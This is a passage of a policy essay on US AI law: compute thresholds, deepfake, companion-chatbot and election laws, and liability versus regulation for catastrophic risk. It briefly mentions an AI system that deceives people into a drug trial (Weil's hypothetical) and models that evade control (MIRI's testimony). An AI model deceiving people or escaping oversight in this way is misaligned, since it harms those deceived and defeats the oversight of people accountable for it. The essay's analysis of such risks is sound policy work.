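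If that is right, some of the most capable models may not legally be frontier models. McCandlish was describing single runs, and SB 53 also counts compute from later training, so a few of these models could still exceed the threshold. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases any that don't. The company remains a frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but the duties specific to each frontier model would cover fewer of its products than legislators probably expected.

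An outsider would struggle to check whether a model is above the compute threshold. When a company discloses nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's test scores. On models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 made this way can't establish that a model is above the threshold.

### Getting the same capability from less compute

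The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

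Those are prices for running models, and they also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies, so training compute does not necessarily fall 13-fold a year too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running prices fell more slowly, by five to ten times a year, and attributed only part of the decline to better algorithms. Still, a model that is cheap to run usually has fewer active parameters, so by the formula above it also needs less compute to train, unless the developer trains it on more text to make up for its size. Estimates of how fast training compute falls are much less settled. A forum post called *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a very steep decline, but the comments below it give several reasons to think the figure is too high.

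According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a frontier model can give dangerous help with a pathogen this year, a model that runs on a gaming computer may be able to give similar help next year, with no frontier developer involved.

Distillation is one way this happens. A developer has a large model produce answers and then trains a small model to imitate them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a number of reasoning tests. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, a single pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold.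 Even with the small model's original training included, the total is only about 3.5 × 10^24. That total does not count the compute that went into R1, although much of the small model's skill came from R1.

A developer or user can also spend more compute when the model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) found that the European and American thresholds leave out this compute entirely. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if it samples repeatedly or reasons at length. The user has to pay for the extra computing every time. A legislator could reasonably worry less about a capability that costs thousands of dollars per attempt, though prices are falling fast enough that it won't cost that much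 for long. Ansari would still keep training thresholds as a first screen.

Small specialised models are a separate problem because they may not derive from a large, general model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a system trained on particular kinds of data could have dangerous abilities in one area while scoring poorly on general tests. The obvious concern is biology, where Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 operations and found none. A model that designs proteins would therefore usually fall below SB 53's threshold, even if it counted as a foundation model.

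### The SB 1047 veto and the California Report

In his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom argued mainly that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

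The expert group he then commissioned published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group advised policymakers not to use training compute alone. It considered compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on the resources used to develop a model, but thought it was best combined with other measures for most purposes. The group saw promise in thresholds based on risk evaluations or a model's observed effects, though it noted practical difficulties with both. It was sceptical of thresholds based on general characteristics of the developer, such as its size.

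Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold as the bill he had vetoed. The legislature had followed the advice not to use compute alone by adding a test of the developer's revenue. Because a company has the heavy duties only if it meets both tests, the revenue test can only reduce the number of companies that have them. It doesn't answer the objection in the veto message that small models can also be dangerous. To cover those models, a law needs a second test that can apply even when a model is below the compute threshold.

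President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, with one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks. Adding thresholds for specific risks would make a frontier safety law broader and more complicated, and a biological one would cover university laboratories. SB 53 has no such thresholds, which avoids these problems but leaves Newsom's own objection unanswered.

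The veto message is more persuasive against SB 1047 than against SB 53 for another reason. SB 1047 would have imposed demanding duties before training began, so a badly placed threshold could have heavily burdened the developer of a harmless model. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so covering a harmless model by mistake does less harm, though missing a dangerous one is equally serious under either bill.

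### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not to lower it. The U.S. House text requires the official to choose the level that best covers the models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. The official must decide at least every two years whether an increase is warranted.

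Those instructions may conflict with the limit on the official's power. Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take less than 4 × 10^24 in 2029, which is less than the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter model in the first example. An Under Secretary who concluded that such models posed a catastrophic risk would have to ask Congress to change the law.

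There is also a serious case for raising the threshold, because a fixed one covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's median forecast is 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and its low scenario is 61. By then, a law meant for a handful of giant companies would apply to many ordinary ones.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which danger it is meant to address. If the main danger is new capabilities that defenders have had no time to prepare for, the threshold should rise as frontier models use more compute. It should fall if the danger is a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, because a small model with that ability in 2029 is no safer than a large one with it in 2026. SB 53's list of causes mostly describes particular abilities, which fits better with a threshold that officials could move in both directions.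 The argument for letting them only raise it is that this protects businesses from a regulator who might lower it too far. California's annual review can recommend a change in either direction, but only the legislature can make it.

### Alternatives to a compute threshold

**Capability tests.** A law could cover any model that scores above a set level on tests of skills such as hacking or virology. This would include a small dangerous model and leave out a large harmless one. But the developer wouldn't know until after training whether the law applied, and the result would depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Somebody would also have to decide which of the many thousands of available models to test, and compute is an easy way to make that first selection.

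**Distance from the best current model.** Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition adjusts as the technology improves, and it tracks capability rather than one of its inputs. They acknowledge that proxies like compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Under their definition, a competitor's new release could change within days whether the law covers a developer. Models for consumer graphics cards follow the frontier closely, so a one-year margin could also cover small developers that the compute threshold was supposed to exempt.

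A threshold could instead be relative, covering any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Epoch AI's median forecast is that only 11 notable models will meet that description in 2030, so the law would stay narrow without constant amendment. However, it would miss models that become highly capable with less compute, and a company couldn't calculate the threshold if a rival kept the size of the largest run secret.

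**Regulating the company.** Duties would depend on the developer's total spending on AI and cover everything it builds. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing companies as a whole, because risk also comes from poor security, weak governance and models that are never released. Under this approach, it would not matter whether the Claude models that McCandlish described crossed 10^26 operations, because Anthropic would have the same duties either way. The approach would miss a developer that spends little but builds a dangerous model, and it needs some way to exclude a large company that spends its AI budget on harmless products. The FRONTIER Act adopts it only in part, since the Act uses spending only to classify companies that have already trained a frontier model.

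**Perplexity.** In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare models by how well they predict text. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. The formal definition uses the model's average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token:

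perplexity = e^(average loss)

Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements and argued that the measure could inform shared safety standards. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

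One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects gains in efficiency. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the operations, the training compute drops but the model's perplexity doesn't change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

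Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures, praised the measure as a research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The first and last objections both arise because developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning. A company could stop just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model far more capable. SB 53's compute total includes reinforcement learning, so the existing law is harder to get around in that respect.

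Pachocki and Kaplan discussed limits that companies would adopt voluntarily. To use perplexity as a legal test, a regulator would need an agreed body of text that no developer had trained on, and a common way to score models that divide text into tokens differently. The test would also not help with deepfakes, because a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show whether an image generator can put a real person's face on a naked body.

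## How laws on deepfakes, child safety and elections set their scope

Laws on deepfakes, companion chatbots and election deception seldom mention the size of a model or the compute used to train it. Their scope depends on the image, the conversation or how close an election is, and on who is harmed. Some also cover material made without AI. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, treats a sexual fake made by hand in photo-editing software the same as one from an image generator.

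| Law | Harm | Models or tools | Who has the duty | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part (federal) | Publishing intimate images of an identifiable person, or threatening to | Any, or none | Whoever publishes or threatens | Publication |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal part (federal) | Intimate images that stay online without consent | Any, or none | Online platforms | After a complaint |
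| Nudification ban (Minnesota, on hold) | Realistic nudity added to a picture of an identifiable person | Any tool that needs little skill | Whoever owns or controls the tool | Access, download or use |
| SB 243 (California) | Self-harm content, sexual material for minors, chatbots mistaken for humans | Any chatbot able to meet social needs | Operator | Conversation |
| AB 2839 (California, struck down) | Deceptive media about candidates or voting | Any digital tool | Whoever distributes the media | From 120 days before an election |
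| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Developer | Mostly at or before release |

### The tools people use

Most of the evidence on deepfake tools concerns small add-ons to free image generators, which fall far below any compute threshold in force. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on two public sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. They found almost 35,000 downloadable variants built to depict particular people, of which 96 percent depicted women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

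The victims ranged from film stars to people with small followings on Instagram. The download counts don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual, and the search could not find privately shared variants. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but the ban doesn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, counts images and videos rather than tools. Its analysts assess public reports and the results of their own searches against UK law. They confirmed 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, and placed 65 percent of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The count depends partly on where analysts look, so it can't measure the total in circulation. But a change in search effort could hardly explain so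 large an increase, and video generators improved greatly over the same period.

Products from frontier developers, including xAI, one of the world's richest AI companies, can cause the same kind of harm as nudification apps. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that the image tool in xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

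### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) divides the law's criminal part into seven offences. Four cover publishing intimate images online, with separate offences for authentic images and "digital forgeries", and for adults and minors. A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone created or altered using AI or other technology. The other three offences cover threats to publish intimate images.

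If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant published it knowingly, and either meant to cause harm or actually caused it. For a forgery, they must also prove that:

- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern.

For images of minors, consent is irrelevant, but the defendant must have meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor up to three.

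Making a deepfake without publishing it is not an offence under the Act. A student who generates a nude image of an adult classmate and keeps it on a laptop, for example, has not published it. Sending it to one friend is harder to classify, because the Act doesn't define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court might limit the word to sharing with the public, although at least one federal court has read similar language to include direct messages. If the word is ambiguous, a judge may have to interpret it in the defendant's favour.

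The other part of the Act applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' content, or that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule. It has opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or provide no way to make them (FTC, 2026).

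It is unclear whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The criminal provisions refer to both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal provisions refer only to the first. The Congressional Research Service describes two readings. Congress may have used two terms to mean two distinct things, in which case the duty excludes deepfakes. But it also defined a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which would mean the duty includes them. The second reading seems better, because the first would let the victim of a deepfake seek prosecution but not removal.

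Critics of the removal rule are more concerned that it will suppress lawful images. Platforms are immune from claims over lawful pictures they remove in good faith but may face a penalty for wrongly leaving a picture up, so their safest policy under a 48-hour deadline is to delete any picture that someone complains about. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no way to contest its removal.

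### Enforcement in 2026

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images and posted AI-generated obscene material showing boys from his community. His phone held more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. Any one developer's refusal to help him would have made little difference, because he had so many interchangeable tools.

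In September, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported that Strahler had received 15 years in prison. The new offence's maximum penalties are low enough that it can account for only a small part of that sentence. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, under older laws.

Other cases rest on the Act more directly. In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York charged two men with posting deepfake pornography, one of them allegedly in at least 360 albums showing about 90 women. Each man faces a maximum sentence of two years if convicted, according to the office's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*.

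In June federal authorities seized two web domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women, including heads of state and legislators. A judge first had to find probable cause to believe the sites were breaking the law, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The warrant suggests that a sexual forgery does not become a matter of public concern just because its victim is a public figure, though probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial.

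The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude one. The Act does not ban these tools, so the FTC accused the companies of failing to provide a way to request removal. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, but a company could add a complaints form, honour every request within 48 hours, and go on selling the service.

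### Minnesota's ban on the tools themselves

Minnesota tried to close that gap in 2026 with a law that applies before anyone publishes an image. *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting people use it to "nudify" a picture. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable viewer would believe it belonged to that person. The victim can sue, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

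The act never mentions AI. It exempts tools that need the user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial, individualised skill and judgement in controlling the output. This probably protects conventional photo-editing software, where the user does most of the work. It is less clear whether the exemption also covers a free image generator that someone downloads, trains on a neighbour's photographs and prompts carefully. If a court finds that this process takes substantial skill, the act will be less useful against the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

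The law is also broad. It has no exception for consent, so a company could be liable for letting an adult alter a photo of herself. Its definition of intimate parts, taken from Minnesota's criminal code, includes the inner thigh, so on a literal reading a clothing shop's virtual fitting room could violate the act by showing a customer in a swimsuit. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemned nudification apps but called the ban overbroad and plainly unconstitutional.

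xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban restricts protected speech, and the US Justice Department backed the company. The district judge refused in September to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing, found no irreparable harm, and did not consider whether its constitutional argument was likely to succeed. The decision also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reported.

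On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI contends that Grok's image tool has rigorous protections, and it has begun suing users it alleges evaded them. The company and the state disagree about whom the law should hold responsible. Holding users responsible spares the makers of legitimate tools, but a victim first has to find out who made the image, and by then the harm has usually happened.

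### Children and companion chatbots

California's SB 243 places its duties on the "operator", the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, so a foreign company can be an operator. The definition might also cover an app store, although duties such as monitoring conversations for suicidal thoughts make sense only for the company that runs the chatbot.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) excludes customer service bots, video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss topics such as mental health or sex, and simple voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship. A game character that can chat about a player's loneliness isn't excluded, so the act covers it if it otherwise meets the definition of a companion chatbot.

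An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If it knows that a user is a minor, it has further duties:

- to disclose that the user is talking to AI, whether or not the chatbot could pass for a human;
- to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break;
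- to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243's duties on reminders and sexual content apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor. The law doesn't require operators to check ages, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may get no reminders. The sexual content rule covers only visual material and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, so an erotic story in text may fall outside it.

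An operator can't let its chatbots talk to users of any age unless it maintains a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. The law does not specify how reliable the protocol has to be, so if a chatbot with a well-designed protocol still encourages one user to self-harm, a court would have to decide whether the operator broke the law. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that a company has many distressed users or that it detects distress well.

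Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, which could matter a great deal to a company with millions of users. If an operator omits the break reminder on 40 long evenings and a teenager is harmed as a result, counting each omission separately would make the minimum damages $40,000.

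SB 243 applies to a three-person start-up as much as to OpenAI, and small companies object to this. When California considered SB 1119, a later bill adding child safety audits, the American Innovators Network complained of disproportionate costs for start-ups, according to the California Assembly. The trade group TechNet complained of overlap with SB 243. Exempting small operators would address the complaint about costs but leave children unprotected when they use those operators' apps.

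### Federal bills on chatbots

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than California's SB 243. As introduced, it would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify every user's age. Chatbots would have to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. The bill would also create crimes, with fines of up to $100,000, for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Like SB 243, it sets its scope by what a chatbot does. Age verification would prevent children from gaining access by lying about their age, but it would also require adults to prove theirs.

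Congress has several competing proposals to protect children from AI chatbots. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, a June 2026 Senate bill on child safety, privacy and parental control. In July, two other senators proposed requiring parental safeguards and banning chatbots from romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

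The House passed a broader package on children's online safety in June by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it omits a duty of care, which senators consider essential. Such a duty would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors, rather than only follow listed rules. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, covering chatbots and addictive design. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. States have also kept legislating, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported in June.

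### Election deepfakes

Election deepfake laws often apply only for a set period before the vote. Texas made it a crime in 2019 to create a deceptive deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Michigan's 2023 law covers the 90 days before an election and allows manipulated media that carry a label explaining that the speech or conduct did not occur. These periods limit how long the law restricts political speech, and they cover the time when a candidate has the least chance to correct a lie.

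Election deepfakes can be quick and cheap to make. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

California's AB 2839, from 2024, covered media that falsely appeared authentic and showed candidates, election officials or voting equipment in ways likely to mislead voters or damage a candidate. It applied during the 120 days before an election and, for media about election officials or voting equipment, the 60 days after it. It covered only distributors who knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Candidates, election officials and anyone who received the content could sue. Parody was lawful only with a label in text at least as large as the largest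 other text in the video.

Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued on the day the governor signed the bill. A label of the required size would have filled the whole screen of his video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law two weeks later and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He accepted that the state had an interest in honest elections but found it could protect them in less restrictive ways, such as replying to false content with accurate information.

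The same judge struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. The judge based that ruling on Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Kohls did not challenge a third California law, AB 2355, which only requires political committees to label their own AI-made advertisements. States can probably still require such narrow labels, but they would do little about fakes posted from anonymous accounts.

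### Why free speech limits these laws more than testing duties

A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose. Speech doesn't lose protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because people could expose such lies without the government's help. Election deepfake laws are especially vulnerable to challenge because courts protect political speech most strongly and because satire often looks like deception at first.

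Laws on intimate images are easier to defend, even under the same test. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing such images without consent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those laws, like the federal Act's criminal provisions, are limited to identifiable victims, require proof of the defendant's state of mind and make exceptions for matters of public concern. Correcting the record also does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, since the humiliation doesn't depend on viewers believing the image is real.

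In August 2026, a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse images at home if they depict no real child, as Cole reported. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material. Whether private possession is a crime can therefore depend on whether the image depicts a real child, and nobody can tell that from the model that made it.

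A duty to test a model for weapons assistance raises much less difficulty. A company's staff ask the model for help with a pathogen, record how useful the answers are, and decide whether the model's safeguards are adequate. This doesn't stop anyone outside the company from saying or publishing anything. SB 53 doesn't prohibit any particular outputs.

SB 53's disclosure duties are more open to challenge, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts tend to allow required disclosures of factual, commercial information. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation. The court considered those reports to be opinions on contested subjects. A frontier developer could argue that its assessment of catastrophic risk is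 also an opinion. Laboratory test results are closer to fact, so a statute that required companies to disclose only those results would be easier to defend.

If a state instead banned AI models from giving weapons instructions, it would also be restricting content. It would have a better case than California had on election parody, because detailed help with a crime gets much weaker protection than political satire. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed murder victims' families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the killer had followed closely. The appeal over Minnesota's nudification ban could clarify how far states may restrict what a tool produces, as opposed to what its users publish. Even if xAI won completely, a duty to test models for weapons assistance would be largely unaffected.

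## Arguments for a separate framework for catastrophic risk

### The Senate framework of 2024

On April 16, 2024, four US senators proposed the first congressional framework devoted only to extreme risks from AI. They were Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and independent Angus King, who sat with the Democrats. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) prints in full the letter in which they explained the plan to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) has the text of the two-page outline that gave the details.

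The outline covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It therefore included specialised models that might not count as foundation models under SB 53, though few such models come near the threshold. It addressed the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, and set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

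Oversight would have begun with companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power, which would have had to report big purchases to a federal overseer and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Developers would have had to notify the overseer before training a model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and meet cybersecurity standards to stop anyone leaking or stealing the model.

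The developer would also need a licence before release. The overseer would consider only the safeguards against the four dangers, so a model that was very good at making sexual deepfakes could still get a licence. The overseer might license a low-risk model for anyone to download, and a riskier one only for use by vetted customers. The senators left open whether the overseer should be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of several agencies like the one that reviews foreign investment.

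The letter also named disinformation, fraud, bias, loss of privacy, threats to elections and the effect of AI on jobs. The senators wrote that solutions to these problems were important and that their framework would be "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks. They separated out the four dangers because they saw them as matters of national security, not because they ranked the other harms lower.

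The working group's report mostly did not address extreme risks, according to Roll Call (2024). In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced a bill based on the framework, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

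The framework covered people misusing AI but not AI acting dangerously on its own. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, pointed this out to Romney's office. It asked for outside audits and for tests, starting during training, of how models behave when they act autonomously. The state laws passed since then do cover models that evade control.

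Supporters of separate laws generally rely on five claims: lawsuits can't deter or repair the worst harms, only developers can prevent them, the rules burden few companies, existing law leaves a gap, and developers hold evidence that the government needs.

### Harms too large for lawsuits

American law controls many dangerous activities through liability. A company that injures people has to compensate them, and the prospect of paying makes it more careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compared liability with safety rules that apply before any accident. He identified four factors that determine which works better: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

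Two factors favour regulating catastrophic AI risk. A developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a pandemic, and it might never be sued if nobody discovers that its model helped make the pathogen.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Such a company treats a liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets, because it can't lose more than it has.

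Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve the risk, preventing $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth the money. But the company can lose only $2 billion, which makes its own expected loss $2 million a year. The measure would save it just $1 million, so it has no financial reason to adopt the measure unless a regulator requires it.

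This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for all the harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing, so the same measure would remove its entire expected loss instead of half. A company would need more than $40 billion in assets for the measure to be worth buying under strict liability, but $20 billion would be enough under negligence. Shavell proved more generally that negligence rules encourage proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does, but that neither rule works if a company's assets are small enough.

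This argument is weaker now that some frontier developers are very rich. Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a $20 billion judgment, but that many AI start-ups might go bankrupt. That sum is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion, but by May 2026 it was $965 billion (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

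A company's valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn, not the cash it holds, and much of it could disappear if the company caused a disaster. The worst harms would also exceed any company's wealth. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Trout puts the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and expects that existing policies exclude many of the relevant losses, including those from warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

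In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes a way for lawsuits to deter even harms too large for anyone to pay for. Courts would award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a system could have caused a catastrophe, since the developer may still be able to pay at that point. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive an extra $20 million.

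Weil acknowledges several obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm. The method also fails if developers don't expect any near misses. Smaller attacks may well precede a major cyberattack, but an outbreak could be the first sign that a model has helped someone release a pathogen.

Weil would also require companies to carry insurance before deploying a model, with the required amount increasing with the model's dangerous capabilities. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends mandatory insurance too, based on the rules for nuclear power, but says it does not replace regulation. Even these advocates of liability therefore want some rules to apply before anyone is hurt.

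SB 53's low harm thresholds are a more awkward problem for this argument. Courts and insurers deal with air crashes that kill more than 50 people, and Trout notes that airlines can buy insurance policies worth billions of dollars. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, points out that Britain's national risk register classifies an event as catastrophic only if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

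The lower limits are easier to defend on the grounds that catastrophic harm can be fast and irreversible, which the Frontier Model Forum also emphasises. Nobody can take back a contagious pathogen after its release, and there may be no time to respond once it spreads. A rule that applies in advance is therefore useful even when the company could afford to compensate the first 50 victims.

Safety rules have weaknesses too. Shavell noted that they are only as good as the regulator's ability to design them. They also don't make a company pay for harm it causes despite complying, so it may continue an activity that does more harm than good. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still release a model whose dangers outweigh its benefits. This is a good reason to use both regulation and liability.

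### What only the developer can do

A developer chooses how to train a model, who can access the weights, how its own staff use the model before release, and which safeguards to apply. A start-up that builds an app on the model does not make these choices. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which both use the same underlying model, shows how much they matter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially dangerous requests.

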